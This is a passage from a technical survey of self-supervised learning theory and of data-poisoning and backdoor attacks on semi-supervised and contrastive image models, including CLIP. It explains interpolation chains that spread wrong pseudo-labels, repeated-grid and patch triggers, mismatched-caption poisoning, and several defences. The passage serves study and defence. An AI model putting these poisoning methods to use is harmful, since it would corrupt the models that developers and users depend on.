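Here x and x⁺ are two augmentations of the same photograph, and x and x⁻ come from independent photographs. The second average pushes the dot products of unmatched views towards zero. A network can estimate both averages without building the graph.

The minimum fixes the representations only up to a rotation and a positive scaling of each picture's list. Neither affects a linear probe, since its weights can undo the rotation and the scaling does not change which class scores highest. Encoders trained with this loss matched or beat several strong contrastive methods on standard image collections. The popular method SimCLR handles unmatched pairs with a logarithm of summed exponentials instead of squares, so the eigenvector result applies to it only by analogy.

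### How large the error can be

HaoChen and colleagues bound the error of a linear probe with two quantities, α and ρ.

α measures how often augmentation destroys the label. It is the error of the best possible classifier that sees only an augmented picture and has to name the class of the original photograph. If a crop shows nothing but grass, for example, this classifier has to guess. When α is small, photographs of different classes almost never produce the same augmented picture.

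ρ measures how well the clusters hold together. Divide the nodes into i groups and find, for each group, the share of its weight on edges that leave the group, which graph theorists call its conductance. The leakiest group sets the score for that division, and ρᵢ is the lowest score that any division into i groups can achieve. In the four-node graph with w = 0.4 and c = 0.1, ρ₂ is 0.1, because separating foxes from badgers cuts only the c edges. ρ₃ is 0.5, because any division into three groups leaves a node on its own. The jump from 0.1 to 0.5 shows that this graph has two clusters.

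Their Theorem 3.8 covers r classes and a representation of at least 2r numbers. The linear probe's error is then at most about

α/ρ²,

where ρ is the value for half as many groups as the representation has numbers. "About" hides constants and a logarithmic factor, so nobody can calculate a real encoder's error from the formula, but it shows how the error scales. With ρ = 0.05, the ratio is 0.4% if α is one in 100,000 and 40% if α is one in 1,000. Halving ρ quadruples it. (The four-node example has two classes, so the theorem would need four dimensions, enough to store that tiny graph completely. The example illustrates the mechanism, not the bound.)

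The ratio can be derived by writing the labels as a list of zeros and ones over the nodes. This list changes little along the edges because α is small, meaning that two augmentations of one photograph rarely have different labels. The eigenvectors that the representation leaves out all change a lot along the edges, by an amount that depends on the gap between 1 and their eigenvalues, so they can make up only a small part of the label list. When all nodes are equally common, leaving them out causes an average squared error of at most α divided by the smallest such gap. Cheeger's inequality, a result from graph theory, implies that this gap is at least roughly ρ².

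Unlike the pseudo-label theorem of Wei and colleagues, this theorem allows a class to consist of several separate clusters. Dogs may form one cluster for each breed, provided the representation has more than twice as many dimensions as there are clusters. The choice of augmentation affects both ρ and α. HaoChen and colleagues proved that when the augmentation adds a small amount of random noise to clustered data, ρ grows at least in proportion to the noise, but too much noise makes foxes indistinguishable from badgers and raises α.

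Like the bound of Wei and colleagues, this one is an average, so it gives no guarantee for small groups. Suppose black foxes make up 0.001% of the data and have no edges to badgers. An attacker adds as many photographs as there are black foxes, and augmentation turns each one into a black fox half the time and a badger half the time. By the definition of conductance, a sixth of the black foxes' weight is then on edges to badgers. For a group 10,000 times larger, the same photographs would put only 0.0025% of its weight on such edges. Whether the encoder would then confuse black foxes with badgers depends on the network as well as the graph.

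### Whether the graph is enough

α and ρ describe the population graph, which includes every photograph that could occur. A graph built only from the training set would be almost empty, because two training photographs almost never produce the same augmented picture. Each photograph would be an island, and the graph would have no clusters to find.

HaoChen and colleagues get around this by assuming that the network comes from a family of limited complexity that can still represent the best solution. A low loss on the training photographs then implies a low loss on the population, even though the training set lacks some of the graph's edges. The number of unlabeled photographs needed grows as a power of quantities such as the network's complexity and the representation's size, whereas reconstructing the graph from the photographs alone would take exponentially many. *Theoretical Foundations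 of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for simpler encoders that compute weighted sums of fixed features.

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue that error bounds for contrastive learning should account for the network's inductive biases. An inductive bias is a tendency of a model or training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They proved that if no two photographs share an augmented picture, an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss while a linear probe on its representations still scores near chance. In that case the loss only requires the encoder to tell photographs apart, so shuffling the representations among photographs scrambles the classes without changing the loss.

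Their simplest experiment uses lists of +1s and −1s whose labels depend only on the first few entries. Augmentation multiplies the remaining entries by a random number between 0 and 1, which shrinks them but keeps their signs, so the original list is always recoverable. Two encoders tie for the lowest possible loss, 4.939, but a probe is 100% accurate on one and 50% accurate on the other. Of the encoders they trained, a small neural network reached a loss of 5.039 and 74.1% accuracy, while a linear encoder had a higher loss, 5.134, but 99.5% accuracy. The linear encoder was more accurate because it was too simple to represent the solutions with low loss and poor accuracy.

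The same thing happened with CIFAR-10 photographs. With the usual augmentations, three kinds of network gave similar results. The researchers then added a few random-looking pixels to each photograph and all its augmentations, so that no two photographs could share an augmented version. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, did not use the pixels and kept its accuracy. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used them to reach a much lower loss, but their probe accuracy fell close to chance. This shows that the same change to the data can ruin one network's representations and leave another's intact. The researchers changed every photograph, whereas a low-rate poisoning attack would change only a small fraction.

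Saunshi and colleagues also tested how much ordinary augmentations overlap. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a classifier to identify which of the 5,000 training photographs an augmented picture came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. If that accuracy held for the whole population, the eigenvalue gap in the proof would be at most about 0.01, so α divided by the gap would be at least 100α. But identifying the source among 5,000 photographs is far easier than identifying it among all possible photographs, where near-duplicates are common, so the test is weak evidence about the population graph. The experiments with different networks are stronger evidence against the theory because they compare encoders directly on unseen data.

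Later theory has mostly brought the network into the analysis. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, proved that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This explains how a representation can work with far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters, a case the 2021 theorem does not cover. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) studies whether contrastive learning recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, and it also finds that the encoder matters. If the training pairs violate a sampling condition called diversity, the loss alone cannot determine the geometry of those variables, and in the paper's experiments more data did not help unless the encoder had suitable built-in constraints. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) continues the work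 on the graph itself, bounding the error with the graph's two largest eigenvalues in place of ρ.

### What next-word prediction learns

Text has its own version of the graph, because words can share contexts in the way that pictures share augmentations. The clearest results concern word embeddings, older and simpler models that give each word one fixed representation and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a proof that such models learn the top eigenvectors of a table of word pairs. The entry for words i and j is

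(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if the words were unrelated. A pair that occurs three times as often as chance predicts has an entry of 1.

This explains why the months form a circle in many models' representations. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the top eigenvectors of a table with that property are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year. Plotting one against the other gives a circle. Researchers deleted every entry for a pair of months from a table of 25,000 words based on Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in the resulting embeddings. The researchers left out "May" because it has other meanings.

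The circle survived because other words also follow the seasons. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, the important eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so removing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the eigenvectors. This suggests that planting a few sentences about two months would also barely change the eigenvectors. An obscure name that appears alongside few other words has much less protection. The researchers proved their results only for word embeddings, though they found the same shapes inside large language models.

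Unlike a word embedding, a language model's representation of a word depends on the text before it. In *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) extended the augmentation graph to this case. Their graph connects contexts to next words, and the weight of each edge is the probability of that context and word occurring together. They proved an error bound that is smaller when the graph is better connected and when contexts and next words have the same label.

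The proof has to replace the usual next-word loss with a spectral one and treat label mismatches between a context and its next word as negligible. The second assumption is hard to interpret when the next word is "the", which is neither a fox word nor a badger word.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, works with the usual softmax form of next-word prediction, which turns the model's scores into probabilities. He compares the distance d between two words' embeddings with the Hellinger distance H between their contexts, which is 0 when the words occur in exactly the same contexts and 1 when their contexts never overlap. His Theorem 1 states that

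√(1 − exp(−b²d²/8)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²d²/8)) + √(ε/p),

where b and B are constants of the model, ε is its average prediction error above the lowest possible, and p is the frequency of the rarer word. When ε is small compared with p, words with similar contexts must have similar embeddings, and words with different contexts must stay apart.

The theorem guarantees very little about rare words. If a word makes up one in a million words of text, √(ε/p) is below 0.1 only when ε is below one hundred-millionth, which is presumably far lower than any real model achieves. Once √(ε/p) reaches 1, the bounds allow any value of H, so the theorem offers no guarantee about the rare strings that some attackers use as triggers. The theorem also assumes unlimited text. The model's predictions alone do not determine d, because stretching all the context representations in one direction and shrinking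 the embeddings to match changes the distances without changing any prediction.

Theory about probes on language models is narrower still. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) describes a proof that if a model's next-word loss is within ε of the best possible, then some linear classifier on its representations comes within a constant times √ε of the best result. The proof applies only to tasks that can be rephrased as next-word prediction, such as judging a film review by whether "good" or "bad" is likelier to follow "Overall, the film was". Because of the square root, reducing ε a hundredfold improves the guarantee only tenfold. Wang also gives a bound for linear probes, but it assumes that linear scores on the representation can approximate the evidence for each class.

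Most of these arguments rely on different contexts sharing next words. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the problem that a long passage usually appears only once in the training data, followed by one word, so the data contains few direct links between passages. The theory of neural collapse predicts that a model trained to the end on evenly spread labels of this kind will place examples with different labels equally far apart, whatever their meanings.

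The researchers tested this with small transformers and three invented languages. In the simplest, each of 800 examples had a unique number, a shade such as dark red, and a shape variant such as small circle, and the model had to predict one of eight combined labels such as "red circle". The labels didn't indicate that "red circle" and "red square" had anything in common, but after 30 passes through the data, the largest model represented examples that shared a colour or shape as more alike. By 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened and the representations had moved towards the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts. Models trained on the other two languages went through the same sequence, with collapse appearing when they were large enough and trained for long enough.

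Large language models probably stay closer to the early stage, since developers usually train them on most web text only a few times. If so, much of what they learn about the similarity of passages depends on how training uses the words that passages share. The graph of contexts and next words does not describe this effect. The experiments used tiny languages with a single prediction per example, so they are weak evidence about models trained on the web.

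## Chains of unlabeled examples that carry a wrong label

An attacker can pass a label from one picture to another by filling the space between them with unlabeled examples. The method began as an attack on clustering algorithms, which sort unlabeled data into groups. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, credit Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the idea of merging two clusters by placing a bridge of points between them.

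### Bridges between clusters

Biggio and colleagues studied single-linkage clustering because security tools often use it, for example to sort malware into families. The algorithm starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, stopping when the remaining gaps are wider than a cutoff. The fox and badger crescents that illustrated the cluster assumption are 0.5 apart at their closest, so a cutoff of 0.1 keeps them separate. If an attacker adds five evenly spaced points across that gap, each step is only 0.083 and the crescents merge, however many photographs they contain.

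The researchers measured the damage by counting pairs of points that are in the same cluster in one result but not in the other, so merging two clusters of 1,000 points each changes a million pairs. They assume the attacker knows the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, which is a worst case. However, anyone can submit files to the public services from which analysts collect malware.

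A bridge point in a malware collection must also be a working program. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) met this requirement by adding actions to existing malware while leaving its original malicious purpose intact. Their target was Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does in a monitored environment. An attacker who again knew everything about the system could completely subvert the grouping with poisoned samples making up 3% of the data. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) needs no information about the clustering algorithm and uses a genetic algorithm to improve the added noise over many rounds.

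Anomaly detectors learn what normal data looks like and flag the rest. In 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues attacked a detector of unusual network traffic, and in 2010 Kloft and Laskov attacked detectors that keep learning as new data arrive. Suppose a detector flags anything further than a distance r from the average of the n points it has accepted so far. An attacker can submit points just inside the limit, always on the same side, and after m of them the average has moved by about r × ln(1 + m/n). Moving it by a full r takes about 1.7 times as many points as the detector had accepted before the attack. The number of points needed to shift an average therefore grows with the amount of clean data, while the number needed to bridge a gap with a chain of unlabeled examples depends only on the gap's width.

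### A path from a labeled picture to the target

Carlini adapted the bridge to targeted poisoning. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular fox photograph, x\*, as a badger. They pick a photograph x′ that the developer has labeled "badger" and add a series of unlabeled blends of the two,

blend(α) = (1 − α) × x′ + α × x\*,

with α running from 0 to 1. At α = 0.25, each pixel is three parts badger photograph to one part fox photograph. The last picture in the series is the fox photograph itself, with no label attached.

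The model first learns x′ from its label. The next blend is nearly identical to x′, and networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, especially after training with augmentation. Once the model is confident enough, it gives that blend the pseudo-label "badger". Training on that blend raises the model's confidence on the following one, and this repeats along the path until the fox photograph gets the same pseudo-label. In terms of Wei and colleagues' expansion condition, the attacker has given the fox photograph neighbours that all have the wrong label.

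Carlini checked this account by saving the model's predictions for every poisoned picture throughout a FixMatch run. At first the model gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%. After ten epochs (rounds of training) it classified x′ correctly. Its predictions for the blends then changed one after another, and its prediction for the target changed at about epoch 80.

The wrong label doesn't fade along the chain because FixMatch turns any sufficiently confident guess into a definite label, so every picture that passes the threshold supports the next one at full strength. The label would fade in older graph-based methods, which link similar examples and give each one the average score of its neighbours. If the fox photograph has one link to a labeled fox and a chain of ten equally strong links to a labeled badger, averaging gives it a badger score of 1/11, or 9%. Liu and colleagues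 (2020) attacked graph-based methods by poisoning the labeled data, which Carlini regards as an easier setting because the attacker controls labels.

When there are few blends, their spacing matters. Carlini compared eleven ways of distributing them along the path. The best was a density proportional to 1.5 − α, which puts half of the blends in the first 38% of the path. When he put nearly all of them close to the badger, the label spread about 90% of the way and stopped. When he put most of them close to the fox, the label often didn't spread beyond the start, but whenever it passed α = 0.25 it reached the end.

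### How often the attack works

The experiments covered three image collections and seven training methods. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, SVHN has about 600,000 pictures of house numbers, and STL-10 has 1,000 labeled pictures and 100,000 unlabeled ones from a slightly different source. Because one FixMatch run took 20 hours of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10, most results come from only eight attempts, each with a random pair of pictures. With so few attempts, any single figure can easily be far off.

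With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts at a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 50 pictures. That was the best result among the eleven spacings compared, so it probably overstates the attack's success slightly. The choice of spacing can't explain much of the result, though, because the same spacing succeeded in seven of eight attempts on SVHN and six of eight on STL-10. Across all three datasets and the three most accurate methods (FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch), the attack success rate was 67% at a poison rate of 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. The poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary pictures as clean models were.

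For a larger sample, Carlini trained 1,600 FixMatch models, one for every combination of 40 source pictures and 40 targets. To make this feasible, he halved the unlabeled data and cut training to a quarter of its usual length, and the success rate fell to 51%. The target's true class made little difference, but the attack succeeded in about 85% of cases when the attacker's chosen label was "bird" or "cat" and 25% when it was "horse". Some source pictures could poison almost any target and others almost none. Carlini could not explain this, and he found no way to identify a good source without training models on it.

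Most of these figures assume that the attacker knows at least one labeled picture. If the attacker starts the path from an arbitrary badger photograph that isn't in the labeled set, both ends nearly always get the same label, but most often it is neither "badger" nor "fox". The first picture to pass the confidence threshold is then some blend in the middle, and its more or less accidental label spreads in both directions. Carlini got better results by also connecting the starting photograph to other pictures, which made the photograph more likely to get the right label early. Even so, the attack produced the intended label in only about half of the attempts at a poison rate of 1%, and in 35% at 0.5%. Every attempt still got the target misclassified, so an attacker who doesn't know the labels mostly loses control over which mistake the model makes.

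Two other variants worked well. Blended photographs look like double exposures, so a person could spot and remove them without any knowledge of the subject. Carlini replaced them with a series of realistic pictures from an image generator, and the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts at a poison rate of 1%. The other variant targets developers who start from an existing model. An attacker with a copy of that model can search for a slightly altered fox photograph that it already classifies as a badger, which makes the path much shorter. This succeeded in eight of ten attempts at a poison rate of 0.1%. Carlini calls it more effective than the basic attack, but its success rate was no higher than the basic attack's seven of eight. Its clearer advantage is that the wrong label reaches the target sooner.

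Several extensions of the attack failed. Splitting the same number of pictures among several paths to the target was always worse than using one path. Adding noise so that no two blends were identical either had no effect or weakened the attack. Carlini also let the attacker insert one correctly labeled picture, but nothing he tried with it worked better than choosing a good source. He couldn't calculate the best spacing because the effect of each picture depends on which others are present. In some failed attacks, the wrong label spread only partway along the path, and then the model's pseudo-labels stopped changing.

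### Whether better methods are easier to poison

Carlini claims that more accurate training methods are more vulnerable. He trained models with 250 labels and a poison rate of 0.2%. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely succeeded against four older methods that reach about 60% accuracy at best, and never against one of them, Mean Teacher. To test whether accuracy was the reason, he weakened the three recent methods with a smaller network and fewer training steps, until they were 70% to 80% accurate. The attack's success rate fell along with their accuracy.

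That test doesn't quite isolate accuracy. A wrong label can take some 80 epochs to spread along the path, so a shorter training run could protect a model even if accuracy were irrelevant. Carlini also raises the possibility that he unintentionally tuned the attack to recent methods because he worked mainly with them, though he thinks this unlikely for such a simple attack. The claim is still plausible for very inaccurate methods, because the path only works if the model reliably spreads labels from one picture to similar ones, and a method that gets 40% of ordinary pictures wrong doesn't do that.

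A developer can also make a model more accurate by giving it more labels, which has a different effect. The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 40 labels | SVHN, 250 labels | SVHN, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
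| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

On CIFAR-10, a hundredfold increase in labels seems to protect MixMatch and UDA, presumably because they rely less on guessed labels. It doesn't protect FixMatch, and there is little sign of an effect on SVHN. So developers can't rely on extra labels for protection, especially with FixMatch, the method they would be most likely to choose.

### Catching the chain during training

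Carlini's first defences examined the pictures themselves. One searches for three pictures that lie on a straight line in pixel space, as simple blends of the same two photographs do. It takes under ten minutes on one GPU but misses chains made with an image generator. Another groups similar pictures and deletes the largest group, which removes the poison unless the attacker shifts or recolours the pictures enough to hide their similarity.

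His better defence tracks the model's predictions during training. Many other pictures influence an ordinary photograph's pseudo-label, whereas a picture on the path depends almost entirely on its neighbours there. The prediction for each poisoned picture should therefore change shortly after its neighbour's, and in the same way. Suppose the badger probabilities of one picture are 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% over four epochs, and those of the next are 10%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The first picture's changes are +40, +40 and 0 percentage points, and the second's are 0, +40 and +40. The two sets of changes match exactly when shifted by one epoch.

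The defence records the model's predictions for every picture after each epoch. It compares the changes in each picture's predictions with the changes in other pictures' predictions one epoch apart, then scores the picture by its average squared difference from its five closest matches. A very low score suggests poison. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 0.2%, clean pictures had a mean score of 0.02, while poisoned pictures had a mean of 0.00003 and all scored below 0.0002. The scores separated poisoned pictures from clean ones perfectly in every setting Carlini tried. When the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poison but also flagged 0.1% of the clean pictures, and removing that many had no measurable effect on accuracy. The clean pictures that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, whose predictions also change together.

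The developer has to train twice, once to find the poison and again without it, so a 20-hour run becomes 40 hours. Carlini expects someone to defeat the defence eventually. An attacker could try to link the path to ordinary photographs, so that the model's predictions for the pictures on the path no longer change only with one another. But those photographs might pull the predictions back towards the correct label.

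### Backdoors that rely on correct pseudo-labels

In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tried to plant a backdoor in semi-supervised models using only unlabeled images. Their attacker knows the classes and the training algorithm, but doesn't have access to the labeled images or know the network's design.

Nearly all existing backdoor attacks failed in the first tests on CIFAR-10. One attack, DeHiB, adds subtle noise to pictures from other classes so that the model will give them the target label, but augmentation destroys the noise. Its success rate was about 1%, compared with 11% to 36% for a version with access to the labeled data. Another attack puts a small patch on pictures of the target class. These pictures get the right pseudo-label, but augmentation often crops out or covers the patch, and the success rate never exceeded about 10%.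 Attacks that use a finely tuned noise pattern as the trigger work well when a person has already labeled the poisoned pictures, but they failed here because the noise stops the model from assigning the intended label.

The researchers concluded from these failures that the poisoned pictures should be genuine examples of the target class, and that the trigger should be a pattern repeated across the whole picture, so that any crop still contains some of it. They used a faint grid. If the attacker wants triggered pictures to be classified as "badger", they add the grid to real badger photographs. The model first recognises the badgers from what it has learned from the clean labels, and gives them the correct pseudo-label. It then trains on many pictures that share both that label and the grid, and the grid is much easier to learn than the many ways a badger can look. Soon the grid alone is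 enough for the model to predict "badger". Unlike Carlini's attack, which needs one wrong pseudo-label at the end of a chain, this attack can work even when all the pseudo-labels are correct. When the researchers tracked FixMatch, the poisoned pictures got the target label first and the attack success rate rose some time later, which fits this account.

With a poison rate of 0.2%, or 100 pictures on CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate between 81% and 97% in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and method, and between 50% and 57% in the other four. Two of those four used FlexMatch, a relative of FixMatch that adjusts its confidence threshold for each class. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points and sometimes rose.

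The attack usually worked well at poisoning rates between 0.2% and 0.4%, but at higher rates the model gave some poisoned pictures other labels, so it associated the grid with several classes. For the same reason, classes that were hard for the model to classify were mostly harder to use as targets. This agrees with Carlini's view that the attacker benefits from a capable model. The comparison between methods is less clear. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch was more accurate than MixMatch but slightly less vulnerable, although MixMatch had 40 times as many labels and was attacked with a stronger trigger.

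The researchers also tried to combine the two attacks, using a series of pictures that ran from a clean photograph to the same photograph with a strong grid. All of the pictures got the target label, but the backdoor was weak. The researchers suspect that the pictures near the clean end contained too little of the grid to teach the model anything. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) also focuses on the labels that a model predicts for poisoned examples, and reports an average success rate as high as 96.9% with simple attacks.

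*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) applies the idea to networks that learn representations and clusters together without any labels. Its attacker controls only a small part of the training data but has full knowledge of the victim's network and training objective, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed.

### Removing the trigger

Standard defences did little against the grid. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, further training on the clean labeled pictures only reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 82%. The best repair method, neural attention distillation, reduced it to 64% but lowered accuracy by five points. A defence that looks for examples the model learns unusually fast also failed, because strong augmentation keeps the loss on poisoned and clean pictures about equal. STRIP, which checks incoming pictures for a trigger after training, caught over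 90% of them for FixMatch on SVHN but failed in the other three cases. The researchers didn't test Carlini's defence. It might not help, since the poisoned pictures get their labels from their own content, as clean ones do.

Later defences exploit the trigger's design. A pattern that survives cropping because it repeats across the picture usually consists of fine detail, which a filter can remove. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, split each unlabeled picture into smooth and finely varying patterns, alter only the finest ones, and recombine them all before training. They can set the finest patterns to zero, copy them from another picture or add noise to them. They report that this reduces the attack's success rate from 99.78% to 0%, with a slight loss of accuracy and no additional clean labels.

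In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) combine a blur with two changes to training. Early on, the model learns which classes a picture does not belong to instead of which one it does, because a trigger can indicate one class more easily than it can rule out all the others. Later, the algorithm blends unlabeled pictures with labeled ones from various classes, which spreads the trigger's association across those classes. They report that the average attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 1.8%. The 84.7% must leave out three older attacks they also tested, which hardly worked even without a defence.

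The defense reduces accuracy on clean data, although the abstract by Wang and colleagues says it doesn't. Against the grid attack on FixMatch with CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.4% while the attack's success rate fell from 91.8% to 3.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than one point. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-100. Blurring alone reduced accuracy to 59.4%, and learning what a picture is not reduced it to 53.1%, so the blending step recovers much of the accuracy that the others lose.

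An attacker who knows about the filter would presumably look for a smoother trigger. The changes to training might still stop it, because they don't depend on how fine the pattern is. Blurring would probably do little against Carlini's path. Blurring is linear, so a blurred blend of two photographs equals the same blend of the two blurred photographs, and the chain from badger to fox remains complete.

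## Poisoned images in self-supervised encoders

The grid attack on semi-supervised models worked because the model learned to recognise badgers from a few clean labels and then associated the grid with the label "badger". A self-supervised encoder trains without any labels, given or guessed. But an attacker who supplies pictures can still choose which things appear together in them, and contrastive training gives those things similar representations.

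### How a trigger ends up beside a class

Suppose an attacker pastes the same small coloured square onto many badger photographs and no others. Random cropping then produces views with different proportions of badger and square. As a simplification, let "badger" and "square" be two perpendicular directions in the representation, and let each view be a weighted sum of the two. If one view is 80% badger and 20% square, and the other is 50% of each, their cosine similarity is 0.86. Training rewards a higher similarity, and the encoder can raise it to 1 by aligning the "square" direction with the "badger" direction.

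The encoder could also reach 1 by ignoring the square, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which will happen. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) argue that the encoder usually keeps the square because, like the grid, it is easier to learn than a badger. An encoder that detects the square can easily match the two views. Since the square appears only with badgers, the encoder comes to represent it as part of a badger's usual surroundings. Eventually it represents a picture containing the square much as it would a picture of a badger, even when there is no badger in it.

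A user unaware of the attack later trains a linear probe on the finished encoder, using clean labeled photographs. The probe learns to classify one region of the representation space as "badger". The encoder maps a fox photograph with the square on it to that region, so the probe classifies it as "badger", although nobody ever labeled a picture containing the square. In terms of the augmentation graph, the attacker has added edges between pictures with the square and ordinary pictures of badgers.

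### Mismatched captions

An image-text encoder such as CLIP is the easiest kind to poison, because the attacker also writes the caption that training matches with the picture. An attacker who wants CLIP to classify a particular fox photograph as a badger can post it several times with captions about badgers. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested this on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web pictures. With three poisoned pairs (0.0001% of the data), the model assigned the chosen picture to the attacker's class, one of 1,000, in 40% of attempts. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million from another collection, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts.

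The attacker pairs one picture with several different captions so that training moves the picture towards the captions rather than the reverse. Either change would reduce the loss on the mismatched pairs, but moving one picture is simpler than moving all the captions. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes the same effect as the poisoned picture moving away from other pictures in its category, and the captions moving away from other captions in theirs.

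Carlini and Terzis note that Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning needs a poison rate a thousand times higher than their attack on models trained with captions. The comparison isn't quite fair to semi-supervised learning, because the caption attacker writes the wrong label into the caption, whereas the semi-supervised attacker can add only unlabeled images.

To create a backdoor, the researchers put a small checkerboard patch, covering less than 1% of the picture, on many different pictures and gave each one a caption about the chosen class. About half of the attempts succeeded with 300 patched pictures among the 3 million, a poison rate of 0.01%. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures. The patch dominated the representations. Two random pictures typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78.

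These figures come from classifying each picture by comparing it with class names. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor sometimes worked with this method but not with a linear probe on the same encoder, and they could not explain why. With targeted poisoning, the two kinds of classifier failed together.

### Visible patches without captions

Saha and colleagues tested whether poisoning pictures alone is enough to manipulate an encoder. They used ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. They pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch at random positions on half of the Rottweiler pictures, which poisoned about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the data. They trained an encoder on this data and then fitted a linear classifier to a small set of clean labeled pictures. Finally, they put the patch on every test picture and counted how many of the 4,950 pictures from other classes the classifier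 labeled as Rottweilers.

With MoCo v2, a contrastive method, the count rose from 25 after clean training to 458 after poisoned training, an attack success rate of about 9%. With BYOL, which pulls matched views together but doesn't push unmatched ones apart, it rose from 32 to 966, or about 20%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 49.9% for MoCo v2 with or without poison, and slightly higher for BYOL with poison than without.

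Later tests of the same attack found higher success rates than these modest ones. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), with the same class, patch, method and poison rate, classifiers mislabeled about 1,410 images, or 29%, as Rottweilers, and an attack on tabby cats reached 48%. Those classifiers were 70% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 50% in the earlier tests, which may account for part of the difference.

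Saha and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation of the attack, that the encoder might learn to associate the patch with Rottweilers from pairs where only one view of a poisoned picture contains it. When they made the patch appear in only one view, the attack failed. This makes sense if both views still show the dog, because the encoder can then match them on the dog and learn to ignore the patch.

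### Using random crops

Other attacks do work with the trigger in only one view, because the two views have no content in common. PoisonedEncoder, a targeted attack, combines the chosen fox photograph and a badger photograph into one picture. When training crops this picture twice, one crop may contain only fox and the other only badger. Training treats them as two views of the same thing and makes their representations more similar. The attacker doesn't need to know the encoder's design or the clean data, only that training uses random crops.

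The chance that two random crops fall entirely within different photographs depends on the crop size. If the photographs sit side by side, each filling half of the width, the chance can be estimated by considering only horizontal position. A crop that covers a quarter of the width can start anywhere in the first three-quarters, and a third of those positions keep it inside the left half. Another third keep it inside the right half, so two crops land on opposite halves with probability 2 × (1/3)², or 22%. The probability falls to 6% if each crop covers 40% of the width, and to zero if each covers more than half.

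CorruptEncoder uses the same principle to plant a backdoor. It places the trigger and a cut-out object of the target class on separate parts of a background image, in the layout that maximises the chance that one crop contains only the object and the other only the trigger.

In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) re-ran six attacks under the same conditions. They trained four kinds of encoder on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison rate and "truck" as the target class. All the encoders stayed 75% to 85% accurate on ordinary images. Both crop attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

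This isn't a fair test of PoisonedEncoder, which was built to change the answer on chosen pictures, not to respond to a trigger. The researchers attribute CorruptEncoder's poor result to the thousands of clean truck pictures in the training set, which they think kept the encoder from learning a stable link between the trigger and trucks. CorruptEncoder assumes that its target class is missing from the pretraining data, as a class from a user's own specialised task might be. The clean trucks are probably not the whole explanation, because another study got success rates of 20% to 55% from an improved version of CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100, apparently with the target class present. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little room for the attack's layout.

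### Triggers that survive augmentation

CTRL replaces the visible patch with a faint pattern in the picture's colour information, where it mostly survives cropping and colour changes. The attacker adds the pattern to pictures of the target class, and the pattern's representation then moves towards the class, much as the patch's did.

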